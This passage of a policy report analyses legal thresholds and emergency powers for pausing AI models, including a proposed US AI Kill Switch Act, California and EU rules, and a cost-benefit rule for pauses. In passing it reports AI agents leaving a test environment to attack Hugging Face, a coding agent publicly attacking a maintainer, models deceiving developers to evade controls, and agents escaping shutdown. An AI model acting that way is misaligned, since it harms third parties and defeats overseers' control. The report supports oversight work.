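Only the bill's unintended-conduct trigger requires damage. Evidence for the other triggers would mostly come from a company's own records, so a surge in attacks or illnesses could meet the bill's definition only through the unintended-conduct trigger.

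### What the damage trigger demands

The damage must come from the conduct of a covered AI system, so officials have to identify the system and find that its conduct "causes" the deaths or losses. The bill doesn't define causation or say how certain officials must be. If an AI agent disables a hospital's network and a patient dies in an ambulance diverted to another hospital, officials would have to link the agent to the outage and the outage to the death. A strict reading would also require them to show that the patient would otherwise have lived.

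The bill's threshold includes deaths but not injuries. Nine deaths and a thousand people in intensive care would not meet it unless the economic damages reached $100 million.

A damage estimate need not be precise if the losses are large. Even the lowest estimate for the attacks on M&S and the Co-op was far above $100 million. Series of smaller attacks are harder to judge. If an AI agent broke into 60 clinics and each lost $2 million, the total would be $120 million, but the bill doesn't specify whether officials may add up separate attacks. It also doesn't specify whether damages include suppliers' losses, which were a large part of the harm in the Jaguar Land Rover case.

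The conduct must also be "unintended by a developer or operator". This covers an agent that acts in ways neither of them intended, but it is unclear whether it covers a criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack hospitals. The company that built the model didn't intend the attack, which might be enough. But if the criminal counts as the operator, then an operator did intend it, and a court would have to decide whose intention matters. The bill doesn't define "operator", but it mentions operators and users separately elsewhere, which suggests that an ordinary customer is only a user. A company could also argue that the attack was the criminal's conduct, not the AI system's. If the trigger excludes deliberate misuse, it also excludes much of the harm that would show up in attack counts and fraud losses.

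The exclusion for testing may also leave out the attack that preceded the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Officials could answer that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

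### The emergency order and the lower standard

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to respond. The response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. The company must keep the model's weights and usage data, which would preserve evidence that investigators need for attribution.

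The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request is considered refused. If officials issued an order on 1 March and the company asked for reconsideration on 3 March, it might wait until 8 March for a decision. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

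The bill mentions a lower standard of proof in its instructions for writing the rules. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The measures include slowing the service, disabling a capability, and moving customers to an earlier version of the model. A surge in break-ins, combined with logs showing criminals were using a particular model, might count as such evidence.

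However, the Secretary only has to consider this requirement and could leave it out. Even if the rules included it, they would require companies to be able to slow or suspend a service, but the bill doesn't clearly let the Secretary order them to do so on a credible risk alone. The separate emergency power requires an incident that has already occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praising the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". This seems to overstate the government's power under the bill.

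Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. But a company that knows its agent broke into a network may not know that ten people died as a result, so it might not yet be aware of an incident under the damage trigger. The bill would also exempt the non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information laws, so outside researchers could not use it to build a baseline.

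The Secretary's power to demand documents and testimony may be the most useful part of the bill for investigating an unexplained surge. Officials could try to use it to get logs from several AI companies at once, instead of waiting for victims and developers to share evidence. The bill doesn't specify how much suspicion would justify such a demand.

### Arguments about the bill and its prospects

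Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that no law requires developers to be able to stop their systems. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who also supports the bill, argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets.

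The sponsors also say the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June export controls, but it is doubtful that the emergency power would cover either case. The testing exclusion may rule out the Hugging Face attack, and according to the public account, the weakness in Anthropic's model had not led to a covered incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives the main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough to solve cyber intrusions. The July break-in at Hugging Face partly supports him. It had been over for a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, so no order could have stopped it. An order might still help against a longer campaign, like the seven weeks of attacks on Mexican government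 bodies, if investigators traced it in time.

Thierer also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum, when they might otherwise compete on safety. He notes that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put US developers at a disadvantage. Criminals could presumably switch to Chinese systems during a halt.

His most serious concern is abuse, because a government that can switch off a communications technology could use that power against speech. Similar worries helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it provides a right to go to court, but a company would have to obey a mistaken or politically motivated order while it appealed.

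On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold majorities and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several areas, including kill switches, but calls the timing uncertain because a Republican president is still in office. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

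### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Gomez and colleagues point out that the harm has to come from a single incident. A thousand separate ransomware attacks could cost $2 billion without reaching the threshold.

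The law also requires the model to have contributed materially to the harm in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang directed the model at each step would probably not qualify under the second of these.

Some incidents below the catastrophe threshold are reportable, but most of these must still involve a death or an injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar that advocates of regulation want to lower to cover incidents like the recent AI hacking. The only trigger Gomez and colleagues identify that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

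The text from the California Legislature requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. In theory, a hospital could use it to alert the state before any AI company did, but the hospital would still have to suspect that a model was involved.

None of this allows the state to stop a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California Assembly staff noted in their analysis of a draft of SB 53 that the new bill did not include this requirement.

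Newsom has since changed his position. In November 2026, his administration published recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate halt if a model posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm or a serious risk of escaping human control. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain the problem itself. The panel behind the recommendations also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

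Under California's proposal, officials could halt an AI model in response to a threat, without first having to tally damage. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

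New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. It now mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it gives the state no power to halt a model after an incident.

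### The EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is much lower. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report an incident once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. A chatbot that a criminal uses to write malware is not normally a high-risk system, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

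Low thresholds can still be hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no agreed measure of "serious harm to a person's health". A company applying the fundamental-rights test would need to know every relevant legal obligation and which of its own data would reveal a breach. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident, because nobody will have time to do so during one.

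EU regulators also have powers to stop AI, separate from the reporting rules. Article 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Article 79 gives national authorities similar powers over AI systems that present a risk. Neither article requires a set number of deaths or a minimum loss, but both apply to an identified model or system, so regulators could hardly use them to pause every coding tool because ransomware attacks had surged.

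| Law or proposal | Harm required | Required link to AI | Can officials order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 10 deaths or $100m; none for three other triggers | An identified company's system caused it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn; any death or injury in some cases; none for deception | The model contributed materially | No, report only |
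| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No, report only |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | One death, or other serious harm | Reasonable likelihood; suspicion if someone died | No, report only |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 93 | None | An identified system or model presents a risk | Yes |
| California's November 2026 proposal | None | An identified model poses an imminent threat | Yes, if it becomes law |

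### A stress test with AI causation as the first gate

Gomez and colleagues' rules for international escalation, which they tested on real incidents, consist of eight criteria applied in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded area, such as military use?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even if no harm is confirmed.
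4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident could end in escalation, in an alert to share information or offer support, or in a decision to discard it.

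| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage with Claude Code; mass-produced sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence operations; false news planted to mislead chatbots |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | The alleged ricin plot; military targeting by AI; a school shooting whose perpetrator had held violent conversations with ChatGPT |

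Criterion 4 made an important difference in the case of the chatbot Grok, whose users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. The images met the threshold for severe harm only when counted together. The laws in the previous table mostly assess one incident at a time, so they could miss harm that builds up from many small cyberattacks. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

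The ricin plot, discarded at the first gate because nobody had confirmed a role for AI, shows how much can depend on that gate. Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot before anyone was poisoned, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. If investigators had found that a chatbot helped, the case would have passed the gate, and criterion 3 would have sent it straight to escalation, the strongest response, despite the lack of victims.

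The criteria allow for different levels of confidence about AI's role, but they have no "keep investigating" result. Adding one would avoid losing a serious case just because nobody had yet examined the suspect's phone.

The test covers only ten incidents, and the researchers wrote the rules they were testing. They also acknowledge that other people might judge some of the incidents differently. But discarding the ricin case didn't depend on a fine judgement about severity, because the researchers put causation first.

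### Notification under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, by contrast require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or a new subtype of human influenza. The government does not first have to establish whether the case came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack.

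For other outbreaks, including those of unknown cause, health officials ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

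Gomez and colleagues modeled criterion 3 on the list of always-notifiable diseases, but unlike the health rules, it applies only after an event has passed a test for AI causation.

The rules for notifying the WHO of outbreaks demand much less than a halt. Notification gives the WHO information and lets it offer help, but its recommendations on measures such as travel restrictions do not bind governments. A false alarm therefore does a country fairly little harm, though some countries have delayed notification because they feared losing trade and tourism.

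### Two invented cases

Suppose ransomware attacks on US hospitals triple for six weeks. Losses reach $300 million, and doctors attribute 12 deaths to delayed treatment. Some of the malware looks AI-written, but nobody has linked it to a specific model.

Suppose also that 400 people in two US cities become seriously ill with pneumonia, and 15 die. Sequencing reveals a virus that matches nothing on record, and there is no evidence of how the outbreak began.

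| Test | Ransomware surge | Unexplained outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | No, because officials can't name a system or company | No, for the same reason |
| AI Kill Switch Act, credible-risk measures | Unlikely without evidence about a particular model | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, incident report | No, because no developer knows its model was involved | No, for the same reason |
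| EU AI Act, restriction on a model | No, because there is no model to restrict | No, for the same reason |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Discard | Discard |
| International Health Regulations | Do not apply | Notify the WHO |

Both cases pass the bill's threshold of ten deaths, but neither could lead to an order. More victims would not change that while the cause was unknown. The EU row covers the same events as if they had happened in Europe.

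Suppose investigators then discover that one gang used a hosted American model in attacks that caused $130 million of the losses and four of the deaths. Those losses exceed the bill's $100 million threshold if officials may add the attacks together. Officials would still have to decide whether the model's conduct caused the losses and whether conduct a criminal intended counts. California would probably not require a report, because the losses are far below $1 billion and people directed the attacks. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the case would now pass the first gate and the attacks would be assessed as a group.

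Suppose police find that a man started the outbreak by releasing a virus he had made with expert-level help from a chatbot. California's law counts serious injuries, so 400 seriously ill people would put the case well above its threshold. The developer would have to report it if the chatbot's help had contributed materially. The federal bill would count only the 15 deaths. Those would be enough for an order, but only if officials first found that giving advice was conduct that caused them, and the 2025 laboratory trial shows how hard that can be to establish. The case would escalate immediately under Gomez and colleagues' criteria. The government would have notified the WHO weeks earlier, when it knew only that an unfamiliar virus was killing people.

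## Can a pause be justified before the cause is known?

Regulators have stopped products on suspicion before. In April 2021, US health agencies paused a COVID-19 vaccine over six cases of a rare blood clot. In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash. In both cases, regulators knew which product to stop, but officials facing an unexplained surge in cyberattacks or illness would not.

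### A vaccine and an aircraft

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a pause in the use of the Johnson & Johnson (J&J) vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases among more than 6.8 million doses. Each patient had a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. All six were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. The agencies also wanted time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

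The pause lasted ten days. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 21 April officials had confirmed 15 cases, including three deaths, among about 7.98 million doses. On 23 April, an advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning about clots. The suspicion had grown stronger, but the committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed the risk.

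A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Two days later, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2019), suspended 737 MAX flights. Its stated reason, which was weak by the standards of a court, was that it could not yet rule out that similar causes had contributed to both crashes.

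The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft fly a day longer, maintaining that it had no data to show the plane was unsafe. It grounded the plane hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring it, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new information from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data, which together indicated "some similarities" between the crashes and "the possibility of a shared cause". The order had no expiry date, and the FAA lifted it 20 months later, in November 2020.

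### Why suspicion was enough

| | J&J vaccine | Boeing 737 MAX | Unexplained surge in attacks or illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified product | One vaccine | One series of aircraft | None |
| Recognisable pattern | A rare clot with low platelets, days after the injection | Two crashes within minutes of take-off, with similar flight data | More of something already common |
| Substitutes | Two other vaccines | Other aircraft | Other AI models, which criminals can use too |

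Six cases could justify a pause because this combination of symptoms was rare enough for a few cases to stand out, and because the reports recorded which vaccine each patient had received. No clots of this kind had followed either of the other two vaccines in use in the United States. A count of ransomware victims has neither advantage, because attacks are common and the count doesn't show whether attackers used AI.

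An AI incident could sometimes meet the same conditions. If five hospitals found malware that, like LameHug, queried a hosted model while running, and the model was the same each time, officials would have a named product and a distinctive pattern after only five cases. That would be much better grounds for a pause than a 50 percent rise in the national total.

When the agencies paused the J&J vaccine, people could get another vaccine that didn't cause these clots. When a company pauses an AI model, its customers can also switch to a competitor's, but so can criminals, and the competitor's model may help them just as much. The easier a model is to replace, the less a pause disrupts customers, but also the less harm it prevents.

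The trading halt of 2010 could be justified before anyone knew what had caused the selling, because it helped regardless of the cause. A pause on AI, however, helps only if AI is contributing to the harm.

### What the vaccine pause cost

In a model reported by MacNeil and colleagues, resuming J&J vaccination at half its earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. Spread evenly, that is roughly three to eight deaths prevented per day. By this very rough measure, a ten-day pause could have led to 30 to 80 deaths and prevented one or two clotting cases, if nobody took another vaccine instead or got this one later. Officials did not have this estimate on 13 April, and they could not yet tell whether the six reported cases were the only ones or whether there were sixty.

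Critics worried more about lasting damage to public confidence. The share of US adults willing to take the J&J vaccine fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent on 19 April, according to MacNeil and colleagues. Among unvaccinated people who were unsure about vaccination, willingness to take the J&J vaccine fell from 33 to 17 percent, but rose modestly for the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines, according to SurveyMonkey's *Demand for J&J vaccine plummets, but vaccine confidence holds mostly steady*.

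It is less clear whether the pause put people off vaccines in general. Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) argues that it did, because vaccination rates started to plunge in every age group at the same time, even though some groups had far more people vaccinated than others. If each group had run out of willing people, the declines should have started at different times. It also argues that a bulletin to doctors would have been enough.

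Surveys mostly suggest, however, that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause did not increase hesitancy. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) tracked the share of unvaccinated Americans who were hesitant or opposed. That share was rising by about 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because as willing people got vaccinated, the remaining group was more reluctant. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no effect on people's intentions and attributed the slowdown in vaccinations to a shortage of willing people.

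Europe offers a better comparison, because only some countries there paused the AstraZeneca vaccine over similar clots in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not and found no significant difference in later vaccination. The comparison isn't fully conclusive, since people in the nine countries would also have heard about the pauses elsewhere.

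The evidence suggests that a short, well-explained pause can badly damage the paused product with little harm to similar ones. An AI company might therefore permanently lose customers over a pause that turned out to be a mistake. The public may also infer more from a pause than officials intend. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) describes a survey of 557 unvaccinated adults who read official material that mentioned "a small number of reports" and then guessed the number of clotting cases. According to a summary of the preprint by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 58 percent guessed 100 or more. If a government paused AI during an unexplained outbreak, many people would probably conclude that AI had caused it.

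### A rule for deciding

A simple way to weigh a pause is to compare the harm it can be expected to prevent with what it costs. Officials should pause if

*p* × *e* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that AI is driving the harm, and *B* is the further harm that will occur during the period if nobody pauses. The share of *B* that a pause would stop, if AI is driving the harm, is *e*. *C* is the harm the pause itself would cause, including lost work and services.

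Take some invented figures for a ten-day pause. It would cost $0.5 billion, the attacks would do another $5 billion of damage in that time, and a pause would stop half of the damage if AI were behind it. Then

*p* > 0.5 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.2

so officials should pause if they think there is more than a 20 percent chance that AI is responsible. They would not need proof, or even a belief that AI was the most likely cause. But if a pause would stop only 5 percent of the damage, *p* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. Even certainty about the cause would not justify that pause, because it would spend $500 million to prevent $250 million of damage.

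An alarm on its own seldom raises *p* to 0.2. In the earlier example with 20 data series, only about 2 percent of alarms were real. On the figures used here, pausing after every alarm would cost $3.7 billion a year and prevent $0.4 billion of damage. If officials paused only when an independent series confirmed the alarm, 56 percent of the alarms they acted on would be real, and the pauses would cost about $0.1 billion a year and prevent $0.3 billion of damage.

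Officials could also raise *p* with evidence about the particular surge, such as prompts found in malware or a sudden increase in attacks that used to require rare skills. This evidence can be useful without identifying a specific AI system, though pausing one system is far less disruptive than pausing all of them.

### What a pause could stop

For attacks by criminals, *e* depends on several things at once. Suppose that 60 percent of the AI-driven damage comes from people using hosted models, that half of them could not switch to anything else, and that 70 percent of the coming damage would result from break-ins that have not started yet. The rest would come from intruders who are already inside a network and may no longer need AI. Then

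*e* = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

and *p* would have to exceed 0.48. If only one company paused and nine in ten of the criminals could switch, *e* would fall to about 0.04, and no probability would be high enough.

The next table gives rough guesses for a pause on all hosted models. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | What the pause would do | Rough *e* |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's own agents attacking others | Stop them, if they still run on the company's computers | 0.9 |
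| Criminals using hosted models to break into networks | Stop new attacks by those who can't switch | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Criminals using open-weight models | Nothing | 0 |
| Scams with cloned voices and faces | Little, because much of the software runs on ordinary computers | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| An outbreak that is already spreading | Nothing | 0 |
| A second release by the same attacker | Perhaps deny the attacker further help | 0 to 0.3 |

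The first row applies only if the agents have not escaped. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down an AI that is confined to data centres, but they are unsure anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would make *C* enormous.

A pathogen that has already been released would keep spreading during an AI pause, so the case for pausing depends on preventing a second release. Suppose a second release would do $1 trillion of damage, and officials see a 1 percent chance that AI helped an attacker who will strike again. If a pause would have a 10 percent chance of preventing that second attack, its expected benefit is $1 billion, twice the cost of a ten-day pause.

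One weakness of this argument is that the attacker could wait out the pause. At $50 million a day, the expected benefit would pay for only 20 days, and officials would not know when it was safe to end the pause. The attacker may also need no more help, having already learned how to make the pathogen or kept some of it. And with *B* this large, small changes in the guesses decide the result. If the chance of preventing the second attack were one in a hundred, the expected benefit would be only $100 million.

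### How far open-weight models trail

Criminals can keep using open-weight models during a pause, so the pause can only take away the extra capability of the best hosted models. If open-weight models trail by six months, pausing every hosted model would leave criminals with roughly what hosted models could do six months ago, and any attack that was possible with AI then would still be possible.

If a surge starts within weeks of the release of a more capable hosted model, and the attacks require something earlier models couldn't do, criminals may have no open-weight substitute yet, so *e* could be fairly high. If similar attacks were already common a year earlier, a pause would probably achieve little. The value of a pause also falls over time, because open-weight developers keep working while the hosted models are off.

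The cases from 2026 show that models a pause would not cover can already be used for serious cyberattacks. The agent that attacked the European telecommunications provider ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so a pause by American companies would not have stopped the attack.

Alaga and Schuett recognised this problem in *Coordinated pausing*, their 2023 proposal for AI developers to pause together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. They asked developers not to publish the weights of their most capable models. That could keep a future pause possible, but it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

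### Defenders and hospitals lose the same services

Hospitals may use a hosted model to summarise patients' records, and security teams may use one to search for intruders. SecureBio already uses AI to review sewage sequences. A pause during an attack or an outbreak could take these tools away when people most need them.

The rule should therefore include *D*, the extra harm that occurs because defenders lose their tools:

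*p* × *e* × *B* > *C* + *D*

Unlike the benefit of a pause, *D* does not depend on whether AI caused the surge, because victims lose the tools even if ordinary criminals are behind it. In the invented example, if weaker defences let attackers do 5 percent more damage, *D* is $0.25 billion and the required probability rises from 20 to 30 percent. If they let attackers do 40 percent more damage, no probability is high enough to justify a pause.

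Officials could exempt hospitals and security teams from a pause, much as the company in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case exempted emergency services. But they would need to set up the exemptions before an emergency, because a company that can't tell its users apart may have to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Criminals would also try to steal the access keys of exempt customers.

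### The case for acting early

Harm can spread much faster than investigators can trace its cause. It took nine days to link the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI. An outbreak in which infections doubled every three days would grow eightfold in that time. OpenAI took at least six weeks to find the Medicare case, and in six weeks the same outbreak would grow about 16,000-fold if nothing slowed it. A company can switch a paused model back on, but no one can undo a death or recall a pathogen or a stolen medical record.

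The 737 MAX case shows that waiting can allow further harm. The FAA did not ground the aircraft after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 it issued a directive warning pilots about the flight-control system involved, and it then completed a risk analysis. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA projected the system could cause 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if Boeing left it unchanged. Koenig (2019), in *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, describes this as 15 more crashes over the next few decades. The second crash came about four months after the directive.

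Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" and that the analysis should have led it to ground the 737 Max. The FAA replied that it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The directive stopped short of a pause and didn't prevent the second crash.

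In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, makes a general case for deciding before the evidence is complete, though the decision need not be a pause. She writes that institutions repeatedly discount evidence because acting on it seems costly or alarmist, and that the warning looks obvious only after the disaster. She proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials that would ask which plausible explanation of the available signals is the most dangerous, and what to do if it were true. It would report to one White House official with the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response.

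### The case for waiting

Easterly's examples are warnings that preceded disasters, such as the September 11 attacks and the Challenger explosion. Judging a policy of acting on warnings also requires counting those that weren't followed by disasters, such as BioWatch's 149 positive results. The aircraft comparison also favours early action, because the FAA had much better evidence than officials would have after an unexplained surge. It knew which aircraft had crashed and had its own projection of further accidents.

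A rule based on probabilities could also be misused for political ends. A government that disliked an AI company could claim that *p* was 0.3 instead of 0.1, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. A company cannot easily show that none of its customers took part in an attack that nobody has traced. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing their estimates with the order and letting a court review them. The FAA's order allowed court review, but it also rested on physical evidence that other countries' regulators could examine.

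Mistaken pauses would make later ones harder. After two or three pauses over events in which AI turned out to have played no part, companies would resist the next order and customers would arrange substitutes in advance, so *e* would fall. Alaga and Schuett face the same difficulty with pauses based on laboratory tests. They want a very high threshold because a pause is intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model, and they leave open how to balance the two.

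The case for acting early is strongest when the harm grows quickly and a pause would slow it. An attack by AI agents that spread from one network to another would meet both conditions. An outbreak also grows quickly, but a pause does nothing to slow it. Most ransomware surges grow slowly enough that taking a few days to investigate would add relatively little harm.

### Responses short of a full pause

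Officials can take measures short of a full pause. A narrower measure may prevent less harm, but if its downsides are far smaller, much weaker evidence can justify it.

The cheapest response is to order AI companies to preserve their logs and search them for traces of the attack, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the names of victims. Suppose this costs $2 million and lets officials confirm AI's role five days sooner. At $500 million of damage a day and *e* = 0.5, those five days are worth $1.25 billion if AI is responsible. Even if *p* is only 0.02, the expected benefit is $25 million. The main objection is privacy, because the companies would be searching innocent people's conversations. Limiting the search to specific traces supplied by victims would reduce the intrusion. The search would also find nothing if the attacker used an open-weight model, so an empty result should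 lower *p* only a little.

Officials can also warn potential victims. Critics of the vaccine pause preferred a similar step, which was to send doctors a bulletin. Warning hospitals about a particular kind of cyberattack helps whether or not AI is involved.

The next step is to limit one capability. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after a problem with the results, but left the rest of the service running. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives this as an example of restricting access in response to a minor incident. It also describes how Chinese regulators restricted the use of the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies in early 2026 over data security concerns.

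During a surge in break-ins, companies could stop unverified customers from using models to scan or attack networks. Suppose this limit costs $50 million over ten days and would stop 30 percent of the damage if AI were responsible. With *B* still at $5 billion, the limit is worthwhile if *p* exceeds about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for the full pause. Some legitimate security testers would lose access, and criminals would try to disguise their requests as ordinary programming, so 30 percent may be optimistic. At 5 percent, *p* would have to exceed 0.2, the same as for the full pause. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act include steps like this.

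A third option is a short pause that lapses unless investigators find evidence that AI is responsible. Suppose they can settle that question within three days. The damage, the cost and *e* are the same as in the original example, with the damage and cost spread evenly over ten days. The table shows the expected net benefit of three policies.

| Policy | If *p* = 0.3 | If *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
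| Pause for ten days whatever investigators find | $250 million | −$250 million |
| Pause now, and lift it on day 3 unless AI is responsible | $495 million | $65 million |
| Investigate for three days, then pause only if AI is responsible | $420 million | $140 million |

A pause that lapses is better than a fixed one in both columns because it limits the harm from a mistake. But when *p* is 0.1, investigating first with the service still running is better than either. Investigating first and a pause that lapses break even at *p* = 0.2, the same threshold as before. An expiry date therefore doesn't justify pausing on weaker evidence if investigators can do the same work without a pause. The case for pausing immediately is stronger if the damage would grow quickly during those three days, or if the suspects could use the time to delete evidence.

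Three days is also optimistic, given how long it took to trace the known intrusions. If investigators needed nine days, a three-day pause would usually end before they knew the cause.

A pause ordered on suspicion should end by default when its time runs out. Alaga and Schuett would keep a model paused until its developer had analysed the danger and met a safety threshold, which makes sense for a model that has failed a test. When nobody has linked any model to the harm, the same rule could keep AI services off indefinitely, since a company can't fix a fault that nobody has found. However, the AI companies hold most of the evidence, and they would benefit if the deadline passed before anyone found it. The order could therefore end the pause for each company only after it had searched its logs as required and let an outside investigator check the work.
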